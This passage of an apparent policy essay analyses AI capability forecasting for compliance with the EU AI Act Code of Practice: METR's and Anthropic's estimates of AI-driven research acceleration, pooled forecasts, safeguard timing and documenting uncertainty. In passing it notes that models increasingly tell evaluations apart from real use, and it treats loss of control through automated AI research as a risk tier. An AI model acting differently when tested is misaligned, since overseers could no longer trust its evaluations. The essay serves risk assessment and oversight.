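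METR had recommended that Anthropic report indicators that give earlier warning. The slope test, which Anthropic introduced with Mythos Preview, only partly meets this recommendation, because it measures acceleration that has already happened.

In the public version of its next risk report, in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, but by less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it "plausible" that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

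If an estimate is just below a threshold and could be wrong in either direction, the chance that the true value is above the threshold is close to half. Anthropic had a reason to put that chance somewhat lower, but the public wording left out the uncertainty. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, and also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

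### METR's own estimate

METR then made its own estimate. From August to October 2026, its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

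System cards for newer Claude models had already reported increases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the figures (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). Together with METR's, they are:

| Estimate | How many times the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| System card for Claude Mythos Preview | 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the break point |
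| System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | at least 1.5 |
| System card for Claude Haiku | about 1.7 |
| METR, using Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, including other developers' models | 1.4 |

Mowshowitz attributes the increase from 1.7 to 1.9 to the addition of models that Anthropic has not released. Based on released models alone, one could argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace of progress had not lastingly changed. The unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend. Outsiders who track public releases see such a change only later, though it already affects the tier-crossing date.

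METR says the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

The choice greatly affects planning. If Anthropic's earlier pace was close to 13.6 points a year, a ratio of 1.1 implies a gain of 15 points over the next year, and a ratio of 2.9 implies 39. The 24-point difference equals almost two years of progress at the earlier pace.

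METR's outlook for the following 12 months is less precise. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. METR had seen Anthropic's forecasts for a future model but published no such forecasts. Nobody can calculate a Brier score for "no obvious bottleneck", so the public will have little to check against the outcome.

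Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public. According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence it withheld included important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR reports that Anthropic withheld this information because it could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, so the public can see those but not most of the evidence behind them.

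Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. METR took no payment, but disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the team member's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

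### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

Anthropic revised its threshold in July 2026. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes two conditions for meeting it. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Because expected progress counts, a forecast alone can satisfy the first condition.

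Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. She argues that its public findings already meet both conditions, because METR estimated a doubling and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration.

Whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold depends partly on how one reads it, so people who agree on every measurement could still disagree. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone accounts for a factor of 1.8. This is enough if the overall pace has to double and AI is plausibly the main cause, but not if AI alone has to double it. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic had asked about a doubling attributable to AI.

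They could also disagree about how productivity turns into progress. Suppose that

speed-up = L^e

where L is the productivity gain and e measures how strongly progress responds to it. Anthropic's estimate for Mythos Preview was that a doubling would need a gain of about 40-fold, which makes e about 0.19. Cotra reckons that about 10-fold is enough, though with great uncertainty, which makes it about 0.30. Anthropic's staff now informally report a gain of about 12-fold. That would mean a speed-up of 1.6 using Anthropic's earlier assumption and 2.1 using Cotra's.

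Cotra also warns that acceleration could cause further acceleration, and that a naive extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year. Forecasts of a much smaller effect had recently seemed reasonable. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### Google DeepMind's index

Google DeepMind also has an internal capability index. In October 2026, it reported that this index had risen at a steady rate and that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

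At the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported. The index's steady slope does not prove that AI contributes little, because improvements get harder to find over time and AI may be maintaining a pace of progress that would otherwise have slowed.

The companies behind Argon and Mythos Preview each attributed a score above its trend to something other than research done by AI. Both explanations may be right, but outsiders cannot test either without internal evidence.

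### Few public dates

Under Measure 10.2, a provider only has to publish a summary of its Framework, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. It may remove sensitive commercial information, so it can comply without publishing any tier-crossing dates.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 both define capability thresholds without predicting when models will reach them. In July 2026, shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI outlined how its safety, security and transparency work fits the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). The forecasts the AI Office receives could be much more detailed than these documents.

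Anthropic came closest to giving a public date for crossing a threshold in a filing before its stock market listing, rather than in its safety documents. It stated there that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI, according to Cotra. It did not specify whether "imminently" meant weeks or months, or how likely the crossing was. Companies have a legal incentive to mention every serious risk in such filings, so the sentence is hard to treat as a calibrated forecast.

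FutureSearch, an outside organisation that publishes probability estimates for AI milestones, considered Google DeepMind still well short of its own alert thresholds for machine-learning research in October 2026.

OpenAI did set a public date for a related milestone. In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the goal of building an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026, and on 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had done so. FutureSearch estimated a 43% probability that this announcement met its own stricter definition of the milestone, mainly because of doubts about the word "autonomous". When a company defines its own milestone and decides whether it has been reached, meeting the date is weak evidence that the company forecasts well. Risk tiers have the same weakness unless the provider names the test and the passing score in advance.

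### Pooled forecasts

In March 2026, the Signatory Taskforce discussed an idea for producing the pooled forecasts that Measure 1.1 allows. Each provider would answer a set of questions twice a year, and the group would see only anonymised answers.

The taskforce's July meeting covered copyright, monitoring how people use released models, and "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a provider accept more risk if a competitor has already released a potentially unsafe model. CADE's summary of the meeting contains no decision on pooled forecasts. The European Commission published an interpretation of the Code in October, but it concerns who is responsible for risk inside a company and doesn't settle the matter either.

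Such a scheme would first need questions that everyone interprets the same way. Two companies might have equally capable models and expect the same six-month doubling time, but if one begins its tier at 16-hour tasks and the other at 64-hour tasks, their crossing dates will be a year apart, and an average of the two dates would be wrong for both companies.

GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds the same problem in tests for biological risk, where providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without requiring providers to make the same ones. That would help the AI Office interpret the answers, but it would still need a shared threshold to combine them.

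### How to combine the answers

Suppose three providers estimate the probability that at least one company will cross a shared cyberattack threshold within 12 months. They answer 5%, 20% and 60%. The median is the middle answer, 20%.

Another method uses log-odds, which stretch out the differences between probabilities close to 0% or 100%. Each probability p becomes ln(p/(1 − p)), so the three answers become −2.94, −1.39 and 0.41. Their mean is −1.31, and converting it back gives

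1/(1 + e^1.31) ≈ 21%

The two methods nearly agree here, but they respond differently to extreme answers. If the first provider says 0.1% instead of 5%, the median stays at 20%, while the log-odds method gives 7%. If the third says 99% instead of 60%, the median is still 20%, but the log-odds result rises to 52%. The median is therefore safer when a participant might exaggerate. However, it also gives no extra weight to an extreme answer when the provider has a good reason for it, perhaps because it has just tested a much stronger model.

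Neither method is right if the providers were answering a different question. If each gave the probability that its *own* model would cross the threshold, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.95 · 0.80 · 0.40 ≈ 70%

assuming that their progress is independent. Whatever the connection between them, this chance cannot be below 60%, the highest single answer. A regulator that took the median of 20% as the chance of any crossing would badly underestimate it.

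### Incentives, shared errors and secrecy

A provider that forecasts an early crossing gives the AI Office a reason to ask about its safeguards, so it may understate the probability. Scoring the forecasts afterwards would discourage this. A provider that believes the probability is 60% can expect a Brier score of 0.24 if it reports 60% and 0.40 if it reports 20%, and lower scores are better. Nobody can score individual providers if the answers are fully anonymous, but an independent organiser could keep the names and give each provider its own score in private.

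Averaging also removes less error than one might hope. If n forecasts each have a typical error s, and the correlation between the errors is ρ, the typical error of their average is

s · √((1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n)

If a single forecast has an error of s, the average of three independent forecasts has an error of 0.58s. With a correlation of 0.8 between forecasts, the average has an error of 0.93s, which is hardly better than a single forecast. A high correlation is plausible because providers can all extend the same trends from Epoch AI and METR. But Anthropic and Google DeepMind reported quite different trends in their own progress, so forecasts based on internal data would add information that public charts lack.

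Anonymity is weak in a small group. The provider that answered 60% in the example can subtract its own answer from the log-odds total and work out that the other two average about 10%. If providers answer twice a year, a sudden rise could also reveal that a rival has finished a promising training run. These problems would remain in practice because the Code's safety chapter applies to only a few companies. Anthropic's redactions suggest that a provider may be reluctant to share such information even indirectly.

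EU competition law also limits what providers can share. Companies can break it by exchanging confidential plans for future products, because knowing each other's plans makes it easier to coordinate instead of competing. Exchanges in the taskforce can still be illegal even though the AI Office chairs it. Under the Code as published by the European Commission, providers may cooperate through information-sharing agreements, but these must protect sensitive information and comply with EU law.

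An independent organiser could collect the answers separately and publish only the combined result, after a delay. Asking about the industry's progress instead of each company's own plans would also reveal less. But Measure 1.1 concerns the provider's own models, so each company would still have to turn the industry forecast into a date for its own models.

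## Which forecasts are good enough for which compliance decisions?

Several kinds of capability forecast are good enough for scheduling a provider's next test. Some are also good enough for planning safeguards, if the provider works from the early end of the forecast range. None is good enough to establish that a risk is acceptable. The accuracy needed depends on the decision because the same error has different consequences. A forecast that is six months off may waste a few days of testing in one case and leave a dangerous model without safeguards in another.

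### Six tests

Other people should be able to reproduce a forecast. Epoch AI gives the formula for each of the eight curves it compared and names its data sources, so anyone can refit the curves. A provider's internal index can also meet this standard if the AI Office gets the data. But publishing a forecast's methods and data doesn't ensure that anyone checks it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), reports that independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the influential models of when AI will match human workers.

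The method also needs a backtest that looks as far ahead as the decision requires. If a safeguard takes nine months to build, accuracy three months ahead is not enough. Long backtests are scarce because the data cover so few years. Epoch AI's test period for the ECI began in June 2024 and its comparison appeared in April 2026, less than two years later, so there was no room for two full 12-month forecasts that didn't overlap. Overlapping forecasts are not independent evidence, since one surprising model affects them all.

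A provider tests a forecast's stability by changing the tasks and the curve and checking whether its decision changes. Suppose it uses every curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of Epoch AI's stability checks, and these curves put the tier crossing 12 to 20 months away. If the safeguard takes a year to build, the provider must start now to meet the earliest date but could wait eight months to meet the latest, so the forecast is too unstable to decide when to start. It is stable enough to schedule a test six months from now, because every curve puts the crossing after that.

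The test behind a forecast must still be able to measure capability at the forecast level. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, advises policymakers to watch the slope of METR's chart more than the latest point, since it hardly matters whether the best model's true time horizon is 12 or 16 hours. That is fair advice for a government looking years ahead, but a provider whose risk tier begins at 16 hours needs to know whether its model has reached that threshold. Fox concedes that METR's tasks at the time could barely measure time horizons that long.

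Even a test that models have not saturated may distort the pace of progress. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, applies the objection to the ECI's scale to every measure of AI capability, arguing that one more point does not always mean the same improvement. A provider can partly avoid this problem by forecasting a fixed event, such as passing the test that defines its tier. Whether the event has happened is then clear on any scale, but the choice of scale still affects the extrapolation.

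It is harder to show that a forecast is relevant to the risk. Bengio and colleagues point out that even if benchmark scores were easy to predict, real-world effects would remain highly uncertain. A smooth general trend can also hide a jump in one skill. For example, models suddenly got much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that labs set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and cross each one only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Kaplan agrees that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. However, a loss forecast could miss a dangerous skill that a model acquires later, through reinforcement learning.

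A forecaster should not benefit from what the forecast shows. Sarma and colleagues note that Meta submitted a specially tuned version of a Llama 4 model to a public leaderboard, and that developers often report substantially higher scores than outside testers find. For compliance, a provider may instead prefer a low forecast that puts the next tier far off. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and to have them monitor its measures of the pace of development. This access and monitoring would make a provider's own figures more credible as evidence.

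### Which forecast for which decision?

The forecasts that are easiest to check tend to be the least directly related to risk. Sarma and colleagues rate compute trends as highly robust signals and specific predictions of when human-level AI will arrive as weak ones. They rate signals on consistency and independence, not on how accurately they predict a date, and they note that compute is necessary but not sufficient for capability. Experts can address a specific risk directly, but others can't check their reasoning by rerunning it.

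In the table, "yes" means the forecast can be the main basis for a decision, and "support" means the provider also needs other evidence.

| Forecast | Timing evaluations | Planning mitigations | Setting the safety margin | Estimating probability of harm | Arguing that a risk is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Yes | Support | No | No | No |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Support | Support | No | No | No |
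| Benchmark index | Yes | Support | Support | No | No |
| Time horizon | Yes | Yes, for tiers set in task length | Support | Support, for cyberattacks | No |
| Expert judgement | Support | Support | Support | Support | No |
| Pooled provider estimates | Support | Support | No | No | No |

Forecast errors do the least harm in decisions about when to run evaluations. A provider knows how much compute it is about to use, and the Code lists training compute as a possible trigger for tests. An index or a time horizon shows roughly how much models change between tests. Efficiency estimates are too uncertain to set a schedule by themselves, because the studies Bengio and colleagues cite suggest a threefold gain a year but cannot rule out twofold or sixfold. They are still useful for correcting a compute trigger. If a provider tests only when training compute has quadrupled, and its methods become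 four times as efficient in a year, it can quadruple effective compute without triggering a test. Expert and pooled estimates can justify an extra test but should not be used to cancel one, since experts have often underestimated the speed of progress and pooled estimates have no track record yet.

**Planning mitigations** requires a forecast date for a particular tier. A provider can define a tier directly in time horizons, which have a separate series for hacking, but it should use the full range of doubling times. Index scores must first be converted into the tier's terms, and index forecasts diverge after about six months. Trends in compute and efficiency help to show when a larger effective training run will be possible, but not what capabilities it will produce. Pooled estimates could reveal that a provider's own date is unusual, if everyone forecasts the same threshold. For manipulation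 and loss of control, a provider may have only expert judgement to plan with, and should keep looking for direct measurements.

**Setting the safety margin.** The margin applies to the model being assessed, whereas compute, efficiency and pooled estimates mostly concern later models. The past errors of a capability index show how far a forecast can miss, and time-horizon measurements can show how much new tools have improved the same model. Experts can suggest which capabilities the tests failed to elicit. All this is better evidence for widening a margin than for narrowing one, because a few accurate forecasts made while a trend was steady are little guide to its next break.

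**Estimating probability of harm.** General capability trends do not measure attackers, defenders or damage. A series of hacking time horizons can supply one input to a model of cyberattacks, but experts have to estimate most of the others. Their estimates may look more informative than they are. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, gives the example of a die with three visible sides, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star could be anywhere from one in six to four in six, depending on the hidden sides, but someone who had to name a single probability might say one third, the share among the visible sides.

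Lohn argues that ignorance of this kind dominates in AI risk. An expert's 25% estimate of catastrophe could rest on solid evidence, in which case catastrophe is only 25% plausible. It could also come from 0.1% support for catastrophe, 0.3% against it and 99.6% ignorance. Support is still 25% of the evidence, but catastrophe is now 99.7% plausible because only 0.3% counts against it. A provider that records only the 25% cannot tell which case applies.

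No forecast is good enough to show that a risk is acceptable. The provider has to show that a specific model, with its safeguards, is safe enough, and a trend describes other models or future ones. An error would also put the public at risk while the provider gained from the launch. Only tests of the model and its safeguards can show that the risk is acceptable.

### How early should safeguards be ready?

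A developer planning mitigations has to choose a single date from the forecast's range. The median is the right choice only if being early and being late are equally bad.

Suppose every month that safeguards are ready too early costs 1 unit, and every month that they are late costs k units. Let r be the date on which they are ready, and F(r) the probability that the provider crosses the tier by then. If the provider postpones r by a short time, it pays at the rate k if it has already crossed the tier and saves at the rate 1 if it has not. The expected change in cost per month of delay is

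k · F(r) − (1 − F(r))

Waiting pays as long as this is negative. The best date is where it reaches zero:

F(r) = 1/(1 + k)

With k = 9, the provider should be ready by the 10th percentile of the tier-crossing date. Shops make the same calculation, known as the newsvendor problem, when they order stock.

A provider might forecast a median crossing date of 24 months, with a 10th percentile of 16 and a 90th of 36. If the date follows a lognormal distribution, being ready at month 24 has an expected loss of about 26 units, compared with about 11 for being ready at month 16. If the safeguards take ten months to build, the provider should start in month 6 instead of month 14. If the building time is also uncertain, the provider can subtract it from the crossing date and start at the 10th percentile of the resulting distribution.

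The rule does not set a value for k. Much of the loss from being early falls on the provider, while the public may bear most of the loss from being late. A provider that counts only its own losses might choose k = 2 and aim for the 33rd percentile, or about month 21. The AI Office cannot judge the resulting date without knowing which losses the provider counted.

Losses may not be linear either. One attack could do all the damage in the first unprotected month, or nothing might happen for a year. If the damage per month grows with the delay, the best date is earlier still. If the provider holds the model back until the safeguards are ready, being late may do little more than delay the launch, so k is lower. Holding the model back does not solve the problem of theft, because the provider needs protection against it as soon as it has the model.

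The calculation also relies on the early tail of the forecast, where the data are thinnest. If the true chance of crossing by the stated 10th percentile is 25%, the provider is acting as though k were 3. A provider that sets k at 99 would need the 1st percentile, which a few years of data cannot reliably provide, so it should start building now.

### Should forecasts guide these decisions at all?

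In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI wipes out humanity. A forecaster can justify a probability with similar past events, a reliable theory or a good track record. For AI extinction, there are no similar events and no theory, and the estimates they cite differ by at least a factor of 100.

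A track record does not help much in judging forecasts of rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probabilities, except that one never answers below 1%. It would take around a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better Brier score. They add that a democratic state should not restrict people's freedom based on numbers it cannot explain.

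This is a good argument against treating the output of a long risk model as a measured quantity, but a much weaker one against forecasts of when a model will cross a tier. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of capability milestones because forecasters can build a track record on them, and they allow that even existential-risk forecasts may help companies with their own decisions. Their remaining objection, that benchmarks are a poor guide to real-world effects, is a reason to choose better tiers. A reader commenting on the essay also objects that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary.

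Sarma and colleagues argue that, as a precaution, security and safety policies should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared by a dangerous capability is much worse than being too early in building the means to test for it. If policymakers waited for certainty, the capability might arrive first.

They also set out the best reply, which is that precaution can justify almost any expense if someone can always point to a possible catastrophe, and that its drawbacks are easy to overlook. Compliance can favour large companies over start-ups, and nobody can count the research it prevents. The quantile rule answers part of this objection, because a finite k gives a particular date rather than "as early as possible", but it cannot show whether the safeguard is worth building.

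A third position is that forecasts should trigger tests but never replace them. Vanschoren's two-tier proposal is close to this. A false alarm leads only to an unnecessary test, and the result can be used to correct the forecast. Sarma and colleagues also favour triggers for reassessment, but warn against automatic tripwires. AI has already passed many milestones that once seemed remarkable, and none changed policy dramatically by itself.

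Providers should not rely on a forecast to accept a risk, but they need forecasts for some other compliance decisions. Nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, so a provider that needs ten months to build a safeguard has to act on a forecast. Every testing schedule also relies on a forecast that nothing dangerous will happen between tests. Tests have limits too, since models can increasingly distinguish them from real use.

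### Can a slow trend justify lighter scrutiny?

The hardest case is a provider that cites a slow trend to justify testing less often. Its best argument is recital (c) of the Code, as published by the European Commission, under which scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk and providers need not duplicate assessments that are still appropriate. If a public, independent trend indicates that the next tier is two years away, frequent tests occupy staff who could be working on a more urgent risk.

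Suppose the Code and the ECI had both existed in March 2024. A frontier provider has set its next tier 12 ECI points above its best model. Non-reasoning models are gaining 6 points a year, so the provider expects to reach that tier in 24 months and asks to test once a year instead of every six months.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the index to April 2024, one month later. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% that October. On Epoch AI's fitted lines for non-reasoning and reasoning models, the frontier would have risen 12 points in about ten months, so the annual test in March 2025 would have come roughly two months too late. A test in September 2024 would have shown a gain of about 8 points instead of the expected 3, in time for the provider to revise its plan.

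The forecast could have passed every test above and still failed, because no backtest includes a break that has yet to happen. About four years of ECI data contain one clear break. If such breaks come at random about once every four years, the chance of at least one in the next year is 1 − e^(−1/4), or 22%. One event is very weak evidence for a rate, but it doesn't support a figure near zero. In a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues cite, AI forecasting experts gave a 20% chance that six years of AI progress would soon be compressed into two, and superforecasters gave 8%.

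A trend can also look slow because of the metric chosen. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU in 2023, and many later frontier models clustered in the high 80s, so a line through those scores would have shown almost no progress. Even when a metric isn't saturated, a provider could mislead the AI Office by accurately citing WeirdML, the only one of Epoch AI's four metrics that showed no acceleration. Providers should therefore have to show the fastest credible series next to the slow one.

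Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who use high estimates of risk to restrict others. The Act already imposes duties on providers, and a provider that cites a slow capability trend is asking for relief from them. By the same logic, the provider should have to justify its low estimate.

A developer could reasonably leave more time between light tests if even the early end of its forecast puts the crossing of a capability threshold well after the next test. It would also need triggers for testing that do not depend on the trend, such as a large training run, a new training method or an unexpectedly high score. It must still do the full assessment before release, because Measure 1.2 requires it whatever the trend.

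The Code lightens a provider's duties mostly on the basis of facts about the model. A provider can skip a six-monthly update of its Model Report if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed, or if it can justify treating the model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a safe reference model. A provider whose models are improving slowly can support that case with test results and does not need the trend.

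## How should a provider document forecast uncertainty?

A provider should document a forecast so that someone else can recalculate it, see which uncertainties its range leaves out, and tell later whether it was right. The Code requires part of this. METR's sample Framework adds a simple form for the dates, but the form leaves out information a reviewer needs.

### What the Code requires in writing

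The Code requires a provider to document the reasons, assumptions and uncertainties behind each tier-crossing date. It also requires a changelog for every update of a Framework or Model Report, with a version number, a date, and an explanation of how and why the provider changed the document. The AI Office can read the changelogs in order to see whether a provider keeps moving a tier-crossing date in the same direction.

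Measure 10.1 of the Code, as published by the European Commission, also requires providers to keep detailed descriptions of a model's architecture, integration into AI systems, evaluations and safety mitigations for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. Providers must also keep track of their "key decisions" and their reasons for choosing a particular state-of-the-art method. The working papers behind a forecast mostly concern these decisions and reasons, for which the Code sets no explicit retention period. Ten years is still a sensible choice, because nobody can properly check a 2026 forecast for 2028 if the provider has deleted the data.

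Martino Lena complains that when providers make judgement calls, such as what counts as a conclusive evaluation or when to stop testing, they do not have to disclose them as decisions. Choosing a doubling time is a similar judgement call. If a provider writes only "we used METR's trend" in its Framework, the AI Office cannot see that the provider had a choice. The AI Office could question that choice if the provider wrote "we used the trend since 2023 and rejected the faster one since 2024 because it is based on fewer models".

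### What METR's template leaves open

In METR's sample Framework, written for a hypothetical developer, the developer fills in the probability, for each risk, that it will exceed the highest tier it has reached so far within a certain number of months. The developer also gives the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for the date when it will exceed that tier, along with a justification, its assumptions and the "uncertainty factors". METR does not present the sample as its recommendation or believe it to be state of the art, which is the standard the Code sets for a Framework.

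Three percentiles are a good minimum. They show whether the range is lopsided, and a provider needs an early percentile to decide when safeguards should be ready. But the template has no field for how the developer obtained them, so readers can't tell whether they came from a simulation or were guesses. It also does not record whether the percentiles assume that the current trend continues.

The forecast event needs an exact definition. The question in METR's August 2025 template was when models would exceed "our current highest risk tier". A developer that had defined three tiers and reached one could have taken this to mean the third tier. The November version refers to the highest tier that any existing model has reached, as the Code does.

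### Where the uncertainty comes from

Suppose a provider's next tier begins at a time horizon of 160 hours, or four working weeks. Its latest model has a measured horizon of 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. These figures are invented, but the doubling times are METR's. The model is log₂(160/16), or about 3.3, doublings below the tier, so at 131 days per doubling the trend gets there in 14 months. The table changes one thing at a time:

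| Source of uncertainty | What changes | Months until the trend reaches the tier |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement of the latest model | Starting horizon of 55 or 8.5 hours | 7 or 18 |
| Fitted rate | Doubling time of 107 or 161 days | 12 or 18 |
| Choice of period | Doubling time of 89 or 196 days | 10 or 21 |
| Choice of curve | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 13 |
| Structural break | Doubling time halves after six months | 10 |

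A provider can estimate measurement error by resampling tasks and attempts, as METR does. The resulting intervals are wide. One main author of METR's original paper wrote that he had "no idea" whether the true time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

Resampling does not correct errors in the human times. According to Fithian, METR had no valid human measurements for 29% of its tasks and used experts' estimates instead. If a provider cannot estimate the size of such an error, it should at least state whether the error would make the forecast date too early or too late. For example, if the long tasks take people less time than the experts think, the forecast date is too early.

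The method used to fit the success curve also matters. Fithian found that giving all models the same slope predicted held-out results better than METR's original method on 11 of 12 measures. A provider should therefore try at least one other fit. It should also attach the whole success curve, which contains more information than the 50% horizon.

METR's 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the fitted doubling time applies only to the trend since 2023. A provider that uses the 89-day doubling time for the trend since 2024 should calculate an interval from the public data or state that it has none.

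The choice of curve matters more the further ahead the tier is. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the provider reaches its tier about a month and a half sooner, but for a tier ten doublings away, the same assumption shortens the wait from 43 months to 28. The METR author gives a more extreme example from the AI Futures Project's model, in which changing one such parameter can move the arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050. If the provider cannot tell from past data which curve is right, it should give the date for each plausible curve and state which one it used for planning.

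Extrapolation cannot predict structural breaks such as a breakthrough or a plateau, as Sarma and colleagues note. A provider can still calculate the effect of a break, as in the last row of the table, without claiming to know how likely it is. If the provider does give a probability, it should say how many past breaks the number is based on.

The benchmarks used to measure capability can also change. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) argues that a forecast date means little if its uncertainty does not account for such changes. The study began as a forecast of AI milestones but became an audit of the evidence. Few records linked capability to resources, new benchmark versions did not always preserve the old scale, and many observations came from a few sources.

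METR's switch to a new task suite cut its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days. This would make the hypothetical provider's forecast date almost four months earlier without any change in its models.

Uncertainty about how capability translates into risk is not in the table because it affects how dangerous a model that reaches 160 hours would be, not when a model will reach that level. If a provider cannot quantify that danger, METR's August template offers a useful pattern. For chemical and biological weapons, the template's hypothetical developer presumes that a model has reached the tier if it matches certain earlier models on benchmarks, unless later evidence, such as a laboratory study, indicates otherwise.

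The provider should also specify how strong that later evidence must be. The trial with 153 novices found no significant benefit from AI but could not rule out a large one, so providers might disagree about whether it is strong enough to justify dropping the presumption.

### Turning scenarios into a distribution

With a starting value of 16 hours, the crossing is about 10, 14 or 21 months away for doubling times of 89, 131 and 196 days, respectively. Using the low and high ends of the starting value's interval widens the range to 4.5 to 27 months.

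The figures of 10, 14 and 21 months are scenarios that each assume a particular rate, and nobody has yet assigned probabilities to those rates. A provider should therefore not enter them in METR's template as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles.

A simulation can turn the scenarios into a distribution if the provider supplies the missing probabilities:

1. Draw a starting horizon h, half the time below 16 hours and half the time above, with a spread on the logarithmic scale that puts 95% of draws between 8.5 and 55 hours.
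2. Draw a doubling time d. Suppose the provider gives 89 days a probability of 30%, 131 days 50% and 196 days 20%.
3. Calculate the crossing time, d · log₂(160/h).
4. Repeat this many thousands of times and sort the results.

The 10th percentile is then about 8 months, the median 13 and the 90th percentile 21. The full range of 4.5 to 27 months contains about 98% of the simulated dates, so a provider that presented it as an 80% range would greatly overstate the uncertainty.

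The probabilities in step 2 are a judgement. If the provider changes them to 60%, 30% and 10%, the percentiles become 7, 11 and 17 months. The provider should report both sets of percentiles, because reporting only one would make a guess about three doubling times look like a measurement.

This simple version also treats errors in the starting point and the growth rate as independent. But if METR has overestimated the length of its longest tasks, both errors make the forecast date too early, so they add up instead of cancelling out.

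The crossing date also depends on when the provider finishes new models. Suppose it expects to complete its next two in months 9 and 15. If both are on the trend, the simulation gives a 17% chance that the first model crosses the tier and a 65% chance that the provider has crossed it by month 15. Outsiders cannot calculate these probabilities from public trend lines because they do not know the training schedule.

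### What else a reviewer needs

A provider should state which version of the data it used and what it excluded, because "METR data" is too vague. On the site Old/New, Poleg cites a later METR results file with doubling times of about 188 and 129 days instead of 196 and 131. Using the newer file brings the slow scenario forward by almost a month and the central one by only a week.

A reviewer also needs to know which models are missing. METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models on its new suite. Of the other 19, some were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to the testing software, and some were too far behind the best models to affect the trend.

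Rival forecasts for the same model can differ widely, as they do for Claude Mythos Preview. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* used Anthropic's capability index to estimate a horizon of 33.8 hours for the launch version, after an earlier estimate of 40.3 hours. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimated 87 hours. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, a model starting at 34 hours reaches a 160-hour tier in about 10 months, while one starting at 87 hours reaches it in about 4. Both estimates build on METR's measurements of earlier models, so neither is an independent check on METR's data.

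The record should disclose conflicts of interest by stating who made the forecast, who approved it and what each of them gains if the forecast date is late. Under the division of labour that the Code presumes to be sufficient, the executive who supports and monitors risk management must not also run research or product development. The European Commission's report on these rules distinguishes that role from overseeing risks, managing them, and providing assurance that the process works. A forecast made by monitoring staff and checked by assurance staff would be more credible than one from the team that wants to launch the model.

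### A specimen entry

This is how the invented provider might record its forecast:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk and tier | Loss of control through automated AI research; 50% time horizon of 160 hours on software and machine-learning tasks |
| Event | The provider first has such a model, whether or not it is on the market |
| Version | 1.0, 1 December 2026 |
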